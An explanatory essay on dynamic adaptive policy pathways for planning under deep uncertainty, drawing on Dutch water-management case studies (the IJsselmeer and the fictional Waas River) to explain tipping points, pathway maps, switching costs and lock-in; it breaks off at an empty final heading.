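# Adaptive policy pathways as an alternative to single-path AI roadmaps

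## Planning backwards from a goal under deep uncertainty

Dynamic adaptive policy pathways (DAPP) is a method for making long-term plans when planners cannot confidently predict future conditions. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents the method for flood protection and freshwater supply in the Rhine delta. Planners on the Thames, in New York and in New Zealand have used similar approaches. A DAPP plan contains several sequences of policies, the conditions under which each policy would fail, and the signals for moving to the next one. The more familiar alternative is a roadmap with one goal and one ordered list of milestones. Plans for artificial intelligence can take either form.

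Anyone who plans decades ahead has to choose between preparing a single sequence of steps and preparing several. To build a single sequence, a planner starts from her goal and repeatedly asks what must come before each step until she reaches the present. If she prepares several, she decides in advance what would make her switch between them. A single sequence is easier to explain and budget, while several cost more to prepare and some of that preparation will be wasted. Which approach is better depends a good deal on how much the planner can know about the future.

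### Backcasting and the backward chain

Backcasting means describing a desired future and working back from it to the steps needed to reach it. The energy analyst Amory Lovins proposed it in 1976 for electricity planning, under the name "backwards-looking analysis". Energy forecasters extended past growth in consumption into the future and looked mainly to large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants to meet it. Lovins thought instead that future demand depended mostly on policies governments were choosing at the time, so it made more sense to pick a desirable future and ask which policies would lead to it. The Canadian researcher John Robinson coined the term "energy backcasting" in 1982. In *Futures under glass* (1990), he proposed the method for environment and development problems 20 to 100 years ahead.

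Suppose a city at a river mouth wants to be as safe from flooding in 2100 as it is today, and its engineers conclude that this requires a movable storm-surge barrier that works by 2070. Construction takes fifteen years, so it must start by 2055. Design and land purchase take ten years, so they must start by 2045. Parliament has to approve the funding by 2040, and it will want a feasibility study by 2035.

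The result is a backward chain, a plan that derives one ordered sequence of milestones from a chosen end state. Each milestone is included because the next one needs it. The exercise is useful because the city learns that a barrier for 2070 requires a study by 2035. But the plan doesn't cover what to do if the sea rises twice as fast as expected, or if residents decide in 2050 that they would rather move the port.

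Backcasting need not end in a chain like this. Lovins allowed for a range of desirable futures. Robinson wanted to compare the feasibility and consequences of different futures, and warned against treating the results as blueprints. In the early 1990s, researchers in the Netherlands, Sweden and Canada began to involve citizens and interest groups in backcasting. *Past and future backcasting* (Quist and Vergragt, 2006) described that shift and proposed a framework for it.

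Backcasting, the practice of planning backwards from a goal, now varies widely. *Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) counted 753 papers on it between 1973 and 2022 and found no standard definition. In one version the paper describes, researchers put most of their effort into images of the future and work out the path last. They first check whether the goal seems reachable without structural change. If it does, they recommend ordinary planning instead.

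Backcasting tends to narrow to one sequence when practitioners combine it with roadmapping, which Kishita and his co-authors note they often do. Roadmaps can branch, but they often show a single line of milestones, which is the simplest thing to draw on a time axis. Dutch water managers, for example, have used roadmaps to illustrate a sequence of measures for the large lakes.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

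Dutch law sets a safety standard for each area protected by a ring of dikes, stated as a yearly probability, such as 1 in 1,250, that the water reaches a critical level. If that figure is correct and stays constant, and each year is independent of the last, the chance that the water reaches that level at least once in a century is 1 − (1 − 1/1250)^100, or about 7.7%. An engineer can use that number to weigh the damage a flood would do against the cost of a higher dike. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases like this, where the odds can be calculated, and called the rest "uncertainty".

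If climate change makes the critical level recur once in 250 years, the same formula gives about 33%. The calculation is no harder, but nobody knows which recurrence rate to use, and experts may disagree about the models used to estimate it.

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely different futures are, or how to value outcomes. The definition goes back to *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) by Lempert, Popper and Bankes. They proposed that planners stop asking what the long-term future will bring and instead ask which actions today would be consistent with their long-term interests.

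Under this definition, any one of the three disagreements is enough for deep uncertainty. Two parties who share a climate model and agree on every probability in it still face deep uncertainty if one puts farmland first and the other wetlands. More research would not settle that disagreement, and it would not always settle disagreements about models or probabilities. Kwakkel, in *Managing deep uncertainty*, traces the problem partly to built-in limits on predicting complex systems and partly to the fact that these systems keep changing while people study them.

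Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, grade uncertainty on a scale. At the lowest level, as with mail delivery, the past is a good enough guide to the future. At the next, as when choosing a supermarket queue, people can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Above that, they can name a few plausible futures but not how likely each is, which is why someone might keep an umbrella in the car. Deep uncertainty is the top level, where planners can at best list many possible futures and at worst know only that they do not know what could happen.

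Dutch planners have been near the top of that scale. In the scenarios available to Haasnoot and her co-authors, sea-level rise by 2100 ranged from 35 to 85 centimetres, and the population, then 16 million, either fell to 12 million or grew to 24 million.

Some climate researchers argue that if experts don't assign probabilities to such scenarios, non-experts will assign worse ones. Others reply that the science doesn't support reliable probabilities, mainly because future emissions are so uncertain. Both sides have a point. A planner who has to commit everything today can hardly avoid weighting the scenarios, at least implicitly, but has less need to if part of the decision can be postponed.

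### Fixed plans and plans that change

Traditional planners pick the most likely future, often by extending a trend, and look for the best plan for it. Marchau and his co-authors call this "predict-then-act". It works well when change is slow, but badly when the forecast leaves out something important. Their example is the Channel Tunnel. Most forecasters of its traffic did not allow for low-cost airlines or for ferry operators changing their prices. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than predicted, with devastating effects on the project's finances.

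A more cautious planner looks for a static robust plan, which gives acceptable results in most plausible futures but is not the best in any of them. In the river-mouth city, this might mean a barrier that works for any sea-level rise between 35 and 85 centimetres. The city will have paid for protection it did not need if the rise is only 35 centimetres, and the plan will still fail if the sea rises by 120, because the planners considered too narrow a range of futures.

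The remaining option is to design a plan that can change. The city raises its existing dikes now, keeps the land at the river mouth free of buildings, and monitors sea level. It starts building the barrier only if sea-level rise passes a threshold it set in advance. Walker, Haasnoot and Kwakkel, in *Adapt or Perish* (2013), call this dynamic robustness and distinguish it from static robustness, resistance (planning for the worst case) and resilience (making sure the system recovers quickly, whatever happens).

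Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that plans change anyway, because policymakers learn as the future unfolds and usually adapt ad hoc. The city with the single forecast will also change course when the water rises faster than expected, but by then it may have built houses where the barrier should go. An adaptive planner prepares for the change in advance, so that it is still possible and affordable when the need for it becomes clear.

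Marchau and colleagues argue that methods of this kind are likely to be worth the effort when the uncertainty is deep, the planner has many policies to choose from, and the system is complex enough to surprise experts. When the odds are well understood or there are only a couple of options, a conventional analysis does nearly as well. If experts can link policies to outcomes by intuition, a few scenarios may be enough.

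### Where DAPP came from

Revising a plan as new information arrives is a much older idea than the method. In 1927 the philosopher John Dewey argued that governments should treat policies as experiments and keep adapting them based on experience. Later authors turned this general idea into something planners could use.

Jonathan Rosenhead and his co-authors, working in operational research in the early 1970s, proposed judging a strategy by the options it keeps open. By that criterion, a first step that leaves four acceptable futures within reach is better than one that leaves two, even if the latter leads more directly to the future that currently looks best. This departs from optimisation because the planner evaluates today's decision by what can still follow it, and does not have to know which future will come about.

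David Collingridge came to a similar view in 1980 from studying new technologies. He argued that people who develop a technology are largely ignorant of its side effects, so they should prefer decisions they can correct later, monitor the effects extensively and stay flexible. Monitoring and flexibility depend on each other, because discovering a harm is of little use if nothing can be done about it.

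James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning in the early 1990s, with the US Army as an early case. Their method begins with an existing plan. The analyst identifies the assumptions the plan depends on and chooses signposts, which are variables to monitor to learn whether the plan still holds.

Adaptive Policymaking, which Warren Walker and others introduced in 2001, grew out of this work. Its users write a basic plan and protect it at the outset against foreseeable problems. They also give each signpost a trigger, the value at which a prepared action starts.

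The other half of DAPP has a more practical origin. When the Dutch meteorological institute published new national climate scenarios in 2006, officials had to change regulations and update every strategic plan based on the old ones. The dikes could still hold back as much water as before, but the plans were out of date because they relied on particular assumptions about the future climate. The next set of scenarios would make them out of date again, so the national government wanted a way of planning that depended less on any one set of scenarios.

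Jaap Kwadijk and his colleagues, in work they published in 2010, answered by reversing the order of the analysis. The usual procedure was to start from a scenario and work out what would happen and when. They started from the policy and looked for the conditions under which it would no longer meet its objective, its adaptation tipping point. Scenarios came in only afterwards, to estimate when those conditions might arrive. Take a dike that is adequate up to half a metre of sea-level rise. When new climate scenarios appear, the half-metre stays where it is, and the planner revises only the date. (If the government changes the safety standard, the half-metre has to change as well. The method reduces the dependence on climate scenarios and leaves the dependence on stated objectives as it was.)

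Once planners know at what point a policy would fail, they can usually choose from more than one policy to follow it. Haasnoot and others developed Adaptation Pathways, a technique for drawing the possible sequences of policies on something like a metro map.

DAPP merges the two approaches because, according to the 2013 paper, each needed the other. Adaptive Policymaking gave planners signposts, triggers and a range of protective measures, but little help in ordering the measures over time or finding a plan's weak spots. Adaptation Pathways gave them a way to order the measures, but no guidance on turning a map of possible routes into a plan that a government could adopt.

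By then the Delta Programme, a large Dutch programme that protects the Netherlands against flooding and secures its fresh water supply, had made flexibility an explicit aim. Its chair spoke of keeping options open and avoiding lock-in, where earlier choices make other pathways impossible or very costly.

### The steps of DAPP

The 2013 version has eight steps, but planners who find the available policies inadequate at step 5 return to step 3. When the plan is complete, officials carry out the immediate measures, start monitoring, and hold the other prepared actions until a trigger occurs.

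1. Describe the system, its constraints and the main uncertainties, and define success in terms of measurable targets.
2. Compare the present situation and a range of possible futures with those targets, assuming no new policy, to find the gaps.
3. Collect a wide set of policies that could close the gaps.
4. Assess each policy in each scenario, estimate its sell-by date (the time at which it reaches its tipping point in that scenario), and drop the ineffective ones.
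5. Assemble the remaining policies into pathways, sequences in which the next policy starts when the previous one can no longer meet the objective, and draw the pathway map.
6. Select a small number of preferred pathways, typically two to four, that reflect different views of what matters.
7. Prepare contingency actions to keep each preferred pathway on course, and choose the signposts and triggers for them.
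8. Write the plan: what to do now, which enabling actions to take now so that later options remain available, what to monitor, and which decisions can wait.

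## Adaptation tipping points: when a policy stops meeting its goal

Planners need to know each policy's adaptation tipping point before they can put the policies in sequence. To find it, an analyst needs a condition that changes over time, an indicator of how well the policy performs, and a target for that indicator.

A policy's adaptation tipping point is the value of a changing condition beyond which the policy no longer meets its target. For a dike, the condition might be centimetres of sea-level rise, and the target is a legal limit on the yearly chance that the water reaches a critical level. That chance grows as the sea rises, and the tipping point is the rise at which it equals the limit. If a policy has several targets, whichever it misses first sets the tipping point.

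This definition doesn't include a year, so the analyst needs a scenario to find one. The scenario gives the condition as a function of time, x(t), and the policy's sell-by date in that scenario is the first time x(t) reaches c.

The dike in the earlier example is adequate up to 50 centimetres of sea-level rise. If the sea rises steadily by 85 centimetres a century, the dike's sell-by date is 50/0.85, or about 59 years away. At 35 centimetres a century, it is about 143 years away. If new research raised the upper estimate from 85 to 120 centimetres a century, the earliest sell-by date would be only about 42 years away. An instruction to replace the dike in 59 years would then be wrong, but the city could still follow an instruction to replace it before the sea has risen 50 centimetres, although it would have less time to do so.

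The separation has limits. If engineers discover a weak layer of clay under the dike, the 50-centimetre threshold changes too. If the dike's safety depends on river flow as well as sea level, it falls short at a set of combinations of the two rather than at a single value of x.

Conditions in real scenarios also don't change at a constant rate. Modellers usually run many possible futures, with wet and dry years in varying order, and get a range of tipping-point dates for each policy. A test on the fictional Waas River used thirty futures. Haasnoot and colleagues think the date only has to be roughly right, for example 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

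Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010), in *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, applied the concept to existing Dutch strategies for flood defence, drinking water and the protection of Rotterdam's harbour. They found that climate change and sea-level rise were more likely to threaten the fresh water supply in the west of the country than to cause flooding there. Policymakers found it useful to have uncertainty expressed as the number of years their current strategy would last.

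The same reasoning works outside water management. *Climate change induced socio-economic tipping points* (Van Ginkel, Botzen et al., 2020) cites a rule of thumb that a ski resort needs 100 days of good snow a year to stay in business. By that rule, 91% of existing Alpine resorts were viable in 2007, and the share would fall to 61% with 2°C of warming and 30% with 4°C. Because these estimates are for given amounts of warming, a new forecast of when the Alps will reach 2°C would not change them.

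### Physical tipping points, milestones and opportunities

The name causes some confusion because "tipping point" has a different meaning in climate science. There, it is a threshold at which a small disturbance pushes a large part of the climate system, such as the Atlantic ocean circulation, into a different state. Feedbacks inside the system drive the change, and people may be unable to reverse it. Van Ginkel and colleagues compared this usage with the one in adaptation planning, where a policy either meets its objective or fails to. This kind of tipping point doesn't require an abrupt change in nature. For example, the sea may rise by four millimetres in both the year before and the year after a dike passes its tipping point.

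For this reason the research project MEDIATION preferred the term "adaptation turning point". Its guidance, *Adaptation Turning Points*, hosted by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), compares what follows such a point to a rocky road. The current policy performs worse and worse, so the people responsible may want to take another route, but they don't necessarily face a catastrophe. A physical tipping point can still cause an adaptation tipping point. If Antarctic ice began to collapse, sea-level rise would reach 50 centimetres sooner.

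An adaptation tipping point also differs from a milestone in a project plan. A milestone is something the planner intends to achieve by a certain date, such as finishing a feasibility study by 2035. If she misses it, her project is late. The sea will reach 50 centimetres whether or not she is on schedule, and when it does, the old policy is no longer enough. Nor is the tipping point a forecast. The sell-by date is one, and it is only as good as the scenario behind it. (AI companies' capability thresholds are similar in this respect, since they describe what a model can do and leave open when it will be able to.)

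Later work on the method added opportunity tipping points, at which a policy becomes feasible or attractive. This may happen because the price of a technology falls far enough or a pilot project succeeds. A coastal protection scheme that relies on natural processes may need a certain water depth and sediment supply before it can work. Without the concept of opportunity tipping points, a planner would treat every policy as available from the start.

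Planners must act when they reach an adaptation tipping point, but they can choose whether to act at an opportunity tipping point. The opportunity may come later than the need. If salt-tolerant crops become profitable ten years after the fresh water runs short, farmers need something else in the meantime. Opportunities can also be temporary. Haasnoot and colleagues point out that engineers can rebuild sluices to cope with a different water level when the sluices are due for maintenance anyway. A dry year can create another opportunity, because the public is then more willing to support large measures.

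### How long the IJsselmeer can supply enough water

The IJsselmeer is a large lake behind a dam in the north of the Netherlands. The IJssel, a branch of the Rhine, feeds the lake, which supplies water to much of the country in dry periods. Farmers use the water for irrigation, and water managers use it to flush out salt and maintain canal levels. Drinking water and industry take very little by comparison.

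In their case study, Haasnoot and colleagues asked how long different policies would keep the supply adequate. They found that the current plan would probably last for about 30 years and that improvements to it would add about 10. They also estimated dates for more substantial changes. The lake levels in the table are in metres above or below the Dutch reference level, which is close to mean sea level:

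| Policy | Sell-by date | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Current plan with more flexible lake levels | 2030–2040 | 0 |
| Send more Rhine water down the IJssel in droughts | 2040 | 0 |
| Raise the lake to +0.1 m, with existing infrastructure | 2050–2060 | 0 |
| Use water more efficiently in the regions | 2050–2070 | + |
| Let the lake fall to −0.6 m in dry periods | 2060–2070 | + |
| Raise the lake to +0.6 m in spring and adapt infrastructure | 2070–2090 | + |
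| Let the lake fall to −0.8 m in dry periods and adapt infrastructure | 2100 | ++ |
| Raise the lake to +1.1 m in spring and adapt infrastructure | after 2100 | ++ |
| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | after 2100 | ++ |
| Turn farmland over to nature or towns | after 2100 | + |

The dates are rough. Adding thirty years and then another ten to 2013 gives the early 2050s, but the first row shows the improved plan failing between 2030 and 2040. Haasnoot and her co-authors based the dates on expert judgement, earlier studies and preliminary model results for only two years, 2050 and 2100, and assumed that the climate and the economy would change at a constant rate.

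The model results showed how much water the country would need in an average, a dry and an extremely dry year, measured in centimetres of lake level. This unit combined rainfall, river flow and farming into a single number that planners could compare with what each policy would add to the lake. There were no model results for policies that reduce demand, so the researchers estimated the savings with the regional water boards. They presented the case as an illustration and wrote that better dates would require a fast computer model of the lower Rhine delta, which did not exist at the time.

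The dates are also based only on the need for fresh water. The paper's definition of success also required avoiding harm to nature, and a higher lake would drown shallow areas that are an important habitat for protected species. Raising the lake could miss that target from the start unless the government also built new shallows and islands, as the paper suggests.

### The choice of target

The paper's stated target was that water shortages should happen no more often than at present, about once in 10 years. By the time Haasnoot and her co-authors finished the paper, newer model results indicated that the dates in the table were for a much stricter target of one shortage in 100 years. If the government accepted a shortage once in 10 years, the current plan might last about 50 years instead of 30.

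Loosening the target gained about 20 years, twice as much as improving the current plan, but it also allowed more frequent shortages. If each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one shortage in 30 years is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%, under the strict target and 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%, under the loose one. Hydrologists can't calculate which of these risks farmers should have to live with. For the same reason, PIK treats the choice of threshold as a normative question. It also notes that planners often overlook the option of accepting some change and adjusting the objective.

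Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, found that analysts take their thresholds from laws, policy studies or discussions with the people affected. But politicians sometimes keep targets vague, according to the 2013 paper, and without a target there is no tipping point. The paper suggests trying several target values and showing what follows from each, which may help people agree on one.

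This answer is reasonable but incomplete. A minister is better informed if she knows that a policy can meet one target for 30 years and another for 50. She may still decline to choose between them, perhaps with good reason, since a vague target may have allowed farmers and conservationists to sign the same agreement.

Something like this happened in the Netherlands, in the same field as the IJsselmeer case and several years after the earlier paper had proposed its remedy. Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2017), several of whom had worked on the Dutch and Thames plans, describe it in *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management*. Officials tried to work out when the next round of fresh water measures would be due, but suspended the attempt because the policy goals were too imprecise to give even an approximate date.

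Planners can often rank policies even without putting a number on each tipping point. People who disagree about how much flooding is acceptable may still agree that a two-metre dike will cope with more sea-level rise than a one-metre dike. A ranking is enough to draft a sequence of policies, but it doesn't show when to switch from one to the next.

A precise target can also cause problems, because a government that reaches a tipping point can relax the target and declare that the policy still works. This is sometimes sensible, such as when protection has come to cost far more than the damage it prevents, but it can also be a way to avoid an unpopular decision. The concept of a tipping point doesn't distinguish between these cases, but a government that published its original target will at least have to explain the change.

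### Gradual and invisible failure

In a survey, the people who drew up the Dutch strategies identified determining tipping points as one of the hardest parts of the approach. Bloemen and colleagues conclude that the concept works best when a steady trend such as sea-level rise forces a clear decision, such as whether to replace a storm-surge barrier. For many policies, the point of failure is less clear.

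Some policies get worse gradually. Suppose the yearly chance of a water shortage rises by one percentage point per decade. Two officials who disagree over whether the limit should be 10% or 12% then disagree by 20 years about when the policy fails, though neither would notice much difference between a 10% and a 12% chance. In general, a small change ΔT in the target moves the tipping point by about ΔT/y′(c), where y′(c) is how steeply performance worsens near the target, so the tipping point moves further when the slope is flatter. Errors in the model shift it in the same way. Some analysts draw such policies as bars that shrink over time, which shows the decline more accurately but doesn't settle when to switch.

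Governments can adjust other policies as conditions change. The Netherlands protects much of its coast by depositing sand just offshore, and it can vary the amount every year to match the sea-level rise it observes. Bloemen and his co-authors argue that determining a tipping point for this policy is neither possible nor necessary. If they are right, the policy is an exception to the claim by Peter Glas, then the Dutch government's Delta commissioner, that "Proactive flood defence is all about finding the tipping points" (Dutch Water Sector, *Uncertain rate of sea level rise calls for adaptive climate adaptation*, 2021).

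That seems right for moderate sea-level rise, but probably not for any amount of it. Dredgers take the sand from the bed of the North Sea, where they have to share space with wind farms and shipping and avoid old explosives. They would need more sand if the sea rose faster. A tipping point for this policy would be a rate of rise, in millimetres per year, instead of a height.

The most serious difficulty is a failure that nobody can see. Suppose climate change has raised the yearly chance of critically high water from the legal standard of 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 250, so that the policy is well past its tipping point. The probability of 40 years without critically high water is then (1 − 1/250)^40, or about 85%, compared with 97% if the dikes still met the standard. Going 40 years without critically high water is therefore very weak evidence that the policy works.

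Peak river flows vary so much from year to year that even rapid climate change could take three to four decades to show up reliably in measurements, according to research that Bloemen and his co-authors cite. Engineers therefore use a model to calculate the tipping point for a policy against rare extremes, and the policy may have been failing for decades before measurements could confirm it.

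## Pathway maps, switching costs and lock-in

When a policy reaches its tipping point, another has to replace it, and the replacement will have its own tipping point. A pathway map shows the possible sequences of policies in one diagram, much like a metro map. Each policy has its own coloured horizontal line. The planner starts at the left with the current policy and moves right as conditions change.

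Each policy's line ends at a terminal, a short vertical bar that marks the policy's tipping point. Circles along the lines are transfer stations, where a planner can change to another policy. The planner can only move forward, because the lines run through time. A dashed stretch means that the policy meets its target in some scenarios but not all. Every complete route on the map meets the target for the whole planning period, so the lines alone don't show which route is best.

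The map has a time axis for each scenario below the lines. The dike from the earlier example has a single terminal, at 50 centimetres of sea-level rise, which lines up with 59 years on the fast scenario's axis and 143 years on the slow scenario's. If climate researchers publish a new scenario, the planner adds an axis without moving the lines.

### How planners build a map

Haasnoot and colleagues built their map for the IJsselmeer from the ten policies whose sell-by dates they had estimated. They put policies that increase the water supply on one side of the current plan and policies that reduce demand on the other, with the longest-lasting ones at the outer edges. Then they connected each policy to every other policy that would extend the period of adequate supply. They drew an extra line with a later terminal for each combination of two policies that reinforced each other.

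Next they removed the sequences that made little sense. One was raising the lake by more than a metre straight away, because the country may never need so much water and can still raise the lake later. Another was paying for a large change in the lake's level and then switching to different crops. They left these sequences on the map in pale colours so that readers who disagree can still see them. The last step is to compare the remaining pathways on a scorecard of costs and side effects.

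### Keeping ships moving on the Waas

The fullest worked example is the fictional Waas River, which Haasnoot, Middelkoop and colleagues based on the Waal, a branch of the Rhine, in *Exploring pathways for sustainable water management in river deltas* (2012). Over the previous 25 years, the water was too low for shipping an average of 29 days a year, or about 8% of the time. The target is to keep this under 2%, or about 7 days a year. A policy fails when it misses the target four years in a row.

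The researchers used three climate scenarios: no change, moderate change (1°C of warming by 2100 and slightly wetter summers) and severe change (2°C of warming and 19% less summer rain). They generated ten 100-year weather series for each scenario, giving 30 futures. They needed several series per scenario because a run of dry years can end a policy early even in a stable climate.

They then ran the current fleet and four alternatives through all 30 futures in a simplified computer model:

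| Action | Cost over 100 years (million euros) | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current large ships (6,000 tons) | – | After 4 years |
| Medium-sized ships (3,000 tons) | 40 | Within a few years |
| Small-scale dredging of the riverbed | 0.015–0.02 | After 77–86 years in the severe scenario, otherwise not within 100 years |
| Large-scale dredging | 0.18–0.22 | Not within 100 years |
| Small ships (300 tons) | 40 | Not within 100 years |

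The current fleet fails after four years because the rule doesn't allow a policy to fail any sooner. "Not within 100 years" means only that the model run ended before the policy failed. This cutoff affects the reported average of 94 years for small-scale dredging. The dredging lasts 81 years on average in the severe scenario and at least 100 in the other two, and the mean of 81, 100 and 100 is about 94. A planner who put 94 years in her schedule would be too late in the severe scenario and possibly far too early in the others.

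The map contains nine pathways. Pathway 1 goes straight to small ships and Pathway 9 straight to large-scale dredging, and neither needs a second step. Pathways 2 to 5 begin with medium-sized ships and soon have to change again. Pathways 6 to 8 begin with small-scale dredging. In the severe scenario, they switch late in the century to small ships or large-scale dredging, or add medium-sized ships to the small-scale dredging.

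Medium-sized ships are nearly useless on their own, and small-scale dredging alone fails before the end of the century in the severe scenario, but together they meet the target until then. A planner who tests policies one at a time and drops the weak ones, as step 4 of DAPP prescribes, could easily discard a useful combination.

Pathways 6 to 8 score best in the severe scenario because they are cheap, delay the large investments and do little harm. Pathways that start with medium-sized ships involve buying a new fleet that is soon inadequate. Pathway 1 requires 40 million euros at the outset. Pathway 9 involves much more dredging than necessary for most of the century. The plan is therefore to start with small-scale dredging, monitor low flows and choose between the three continuations later. In the two milder scenarios, nobody has to make that choice within the century.

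The main argument against Pathway 9 is possible damage to river life. According to the table, large-scale dredging costs at most about 0.2 million euros more than small-scale dredging over a century, which is trivial next to the cost of new ships. The scorecard also rates Pathways 1 and 9 as reducing flexibility. This is easy to see for small ships, since shipping companies can't recover the price of a new fleet, but less obvious for dredging, which the river's managers have to repeat every year and could presumably stop.

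### Switching costs

The plan for the Waas also depends on an assumption by Haasnoot and colleagues that the river's managers can move from small-scale dredging to any of the other actions at no extra cost. Starting small is hard to argue against if it costs almost nothing and closes off no options.

Most infrastructure is harder to change. A switching cost, or transfer cost, is the cost of moving from one policy to the next, beyond the next policy's normal price. It includes removing, moving or rebuilding whatever is in the way. The Maeslant barrier, which protects Rotterdam from storm surges, cost about €450 million in the 1990s. If the sea rises faster than its designers expected, the barrier may have to close often enough to obstruct the harbour about 25 years before its design life ends. Replacing it would cost about €956 million, of which only €10 million is for dismantling.

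The more serious obstacle to switching is often what people have built in the meantime. A dike makes the land behind it safer, so more people move there, and their houses then justify a higher dike. If the government later wants to widen the river instead, it has to buy and demolish those houses, which is a case of lock-in. In the flood-protection half of the Waas study, Haasnoot and her co-authors warn that growing towns could use up the space for widening the river, and suggest widening it first and raising the dikes later, or at least reserving the land.

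A small example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. A town needs a dike, which costs 100 million euros, and a wider river, which costs 150 million. It must do one now and the other in 40 years, and either order protects it equally well. If it builds the dike first, people will build on the land that the river needs, and moving them will cost an extra S. With a yearly discount rate r, the present costs are:

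- Dike first: 100 + (150 + S)/(1 + r)^40
- Widening first: 150 + 100/(1 + r)^40

The table gives the results in millions of euros:

| | S = 0, r = 3% | S = 200, r = 3% | S = 200, r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dike first | 146 | 207 | 150 |
| Widening first | 181 | 181 | 164 |

Without a switching cost, the town should build the dike first, because that postpones the more expensive project. With a switching cost of 200 million, widening first is cheaper at a discount rate of 3%, but building the dike first is cheaper at 5%. In general, widening first is cheaper if the switching cost S exceeds 50 million × ((1 + r)^40 − 1), where r is the discount rate. This threshold is 113 million at 3% and 302 million at 5%. Economists disagree about the right discount rate for public works by more than two percentage points, so the choice of rate alone can decide a ranking like this.

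A stylised economic evaluation based on the Waal gave a similar result. Over 40 years, before any switch, a low dike had the highest net present value (discounted benefits minus discounted costs). Over 80 years, widening the river a little and adding a low dike later was better than the reverse order. Without switching costs, the two orders ranked about equally. Development banks have commonly evaluated projects over 20 or 30 years, which is too short to include a switch in year 40.

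### Enabling actions

The town could also build the dike first and prohibit building on the land it may need later. Suppose this costs 20 million euros now in compensation to landowners and removes the switching cost entirely. The total is then 166 million at a discount rate of 3% and 141 million at 5%, in both cases less than for either order without the prohibition.

As an enabling action for the IJsselmeer, Haasnoot and colleagues propose planning rules that allow only adaptable buildings outside the dikes. The government could then still raise the lake's water level substantially, which it would not need to do before about 2080. They also suggest paying for research into crops that tolerate drought or salt, because these crops must be developed before farmers can switch to them.

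Enabling actions cost money even if the option is never needed. In the example, the town spends 20 million to avoid a future cost with a present value of 61 million at a 3% discount rate, so the prohibition pays for itself on average if the chance of needing the wider river is at least about one in three. The prohibition also has to last, and a council that reserves land for 40 years relies on its successors to refuse every developer who wants to build there.

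Maven's Notebook's *Using an adaptation pathways approach to explore the solution space* (2024) reports a talk that uses the same river map. The speaker recommends the approach for long-lived decisions that have large effects on society, are made under deep uncertainty and risk path dependency, meaning that one decision limits the next. Planners have less need for a map when they can easily reverse their decisions.

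### Decision points and the three perspectives

People who agree on a pathway map may still prefer different pathways. Haasnoot and her co-authors represented such disagreements about the IJsselmeer with three stereotypes from the anthropologist Mary Douglas's cultural theory. The Hierarchist trusts the government to control nature and prefers to manage water levels and water use. The Egalitarian puts the environment and equity first, and would change crops or move farms to suit the water available. The Individualist relies on markets and technology, and favours efficient water use and drought-tolerant crops.

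The researchers drew a preferred pathway for each. A decision point is the moment by which a choice between pathways must be made, and on the map these points lie where the preferred pathways diverge. The IJsselmeer map has three: at the end of the current plan, after a small rise in the lake's level with existing infrastructure, and after the regions have made their water use more efficient. As long as the pathways run together, the parties don't have to settle their disagreement. (In practice they have to decide some time before the fork, because building takes time.)

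One decision point comes at the end of the current plan, so the three pathways don't all share a first step. Haasnoot and colleagues find common ground by combining them. The regions would first use water more efficiently, and the government could then raise the lake by 10 centimetres. If that wasn't enough, it could either raise the lake further or encourage farmers to change crops. The researchers call a first step like this socially robust because they think all three types could accept it.

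This is plausible, but the researchers assigned the preferences. Real farmers and conservationists may oppose a first step because of what it could lead to. They may also disagree about when a policy has failed. In the flood part of the Waas study, compared with the Hierarchist, the Egalitarian accepted twice as much damage and the Individualist half as much. These differences moved the sell-by dates more than the differences between climate scenarios did.

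### Too many pathways

One objection is that the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with the number of actions. If no action occurs twice, four actions can form 64 sequences of one to four steps. Ten policies, as in the IJsselmeer case, can form almost ten million sequences of up to ten steps. Haasnoot and colleagues concede that in a real case the number of pathways "can be huge".

Much of this growth is harmless. In the Waas case, no further policy is needed after small ships or large-scale dredging, which largely explains why the map has only nine pathways. Removing illogical sequences shortens the list further. But when many policies are available and most eventually fail, planners can't compare all the sequences by hand, and their intuition about which ones to discard may be wrong.

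In *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways*, Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016) used a genetic algorithm to build pathways. The algorithm tests a set of candidates, keeps the better ones, combines and alters them, and repeats. The researchers had first tried this in 2015 on flood protection for the Waas, with 20 measures such as higher dikes, a wider river and floating houses. The algorithm built pathways of up to three measures and tested each in 150 futures for cost, damage and deaths. The search took about a week on one workstation.

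It found 74 pathways that no other candidate beat on all three criteria, which the researchers merged into 11. Some included measures that earlier work had discarded for performing poorly alone. But the pathways were either very expensive and effective or very cheap and weak, with little in between. The researchers suspected that this gap came from their measure of robustness, which multiplied the median result by one plus the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the results).

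When applied to costs, this measure penalises the savings an adaptive plan is meant to achieve. Suppose a fixed plan costs 100 million euros in every future. Its score is 100 × (1 + 0) = 100, where lower is better. An adaptive plan costs 100 million in half the futures and 50 million in the other half, because the town never needs the second step. Its median is 75 and its interquartile range is 50, so its score is 75 × (1 + 50) = 3,825. The adaptive plan scores far worse even though it never costs more than the fixed plan and costs half as much in half the futures.

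In 2016 the researchers searched again, treating the average and the spread as separate criteria. This time the program found some pathways that were almost as effective as the most expensive ones and much cheaper on average, though their costs varied more.

The new results also showed a limit of drawing several time axes under one map. Faster climate change mostly brought the same steps forward, which an extra axis can show, but urban growth changed which steps were useful, which it cannot. For example, earlier evacuation alarms were useful only in futures where the urban population declined. The researchers therefore drew four maps, one for each combination of severe or limited climate change and growing or shrinking towns.

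A search like this needs a fast computer model, which the IJsselmeer study lacked, and it doesn't make the result easier for a minister to read. For senior officials, Haasnoot and her co-authors suggest a simplified map with only the preferred pathways, backed by the full version. That seems sensible, since an official choosing this year's measures needs to know which later options those measures leave open, but not the exact order of steps in 2080.

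### Decision trees, real options and robust decision making

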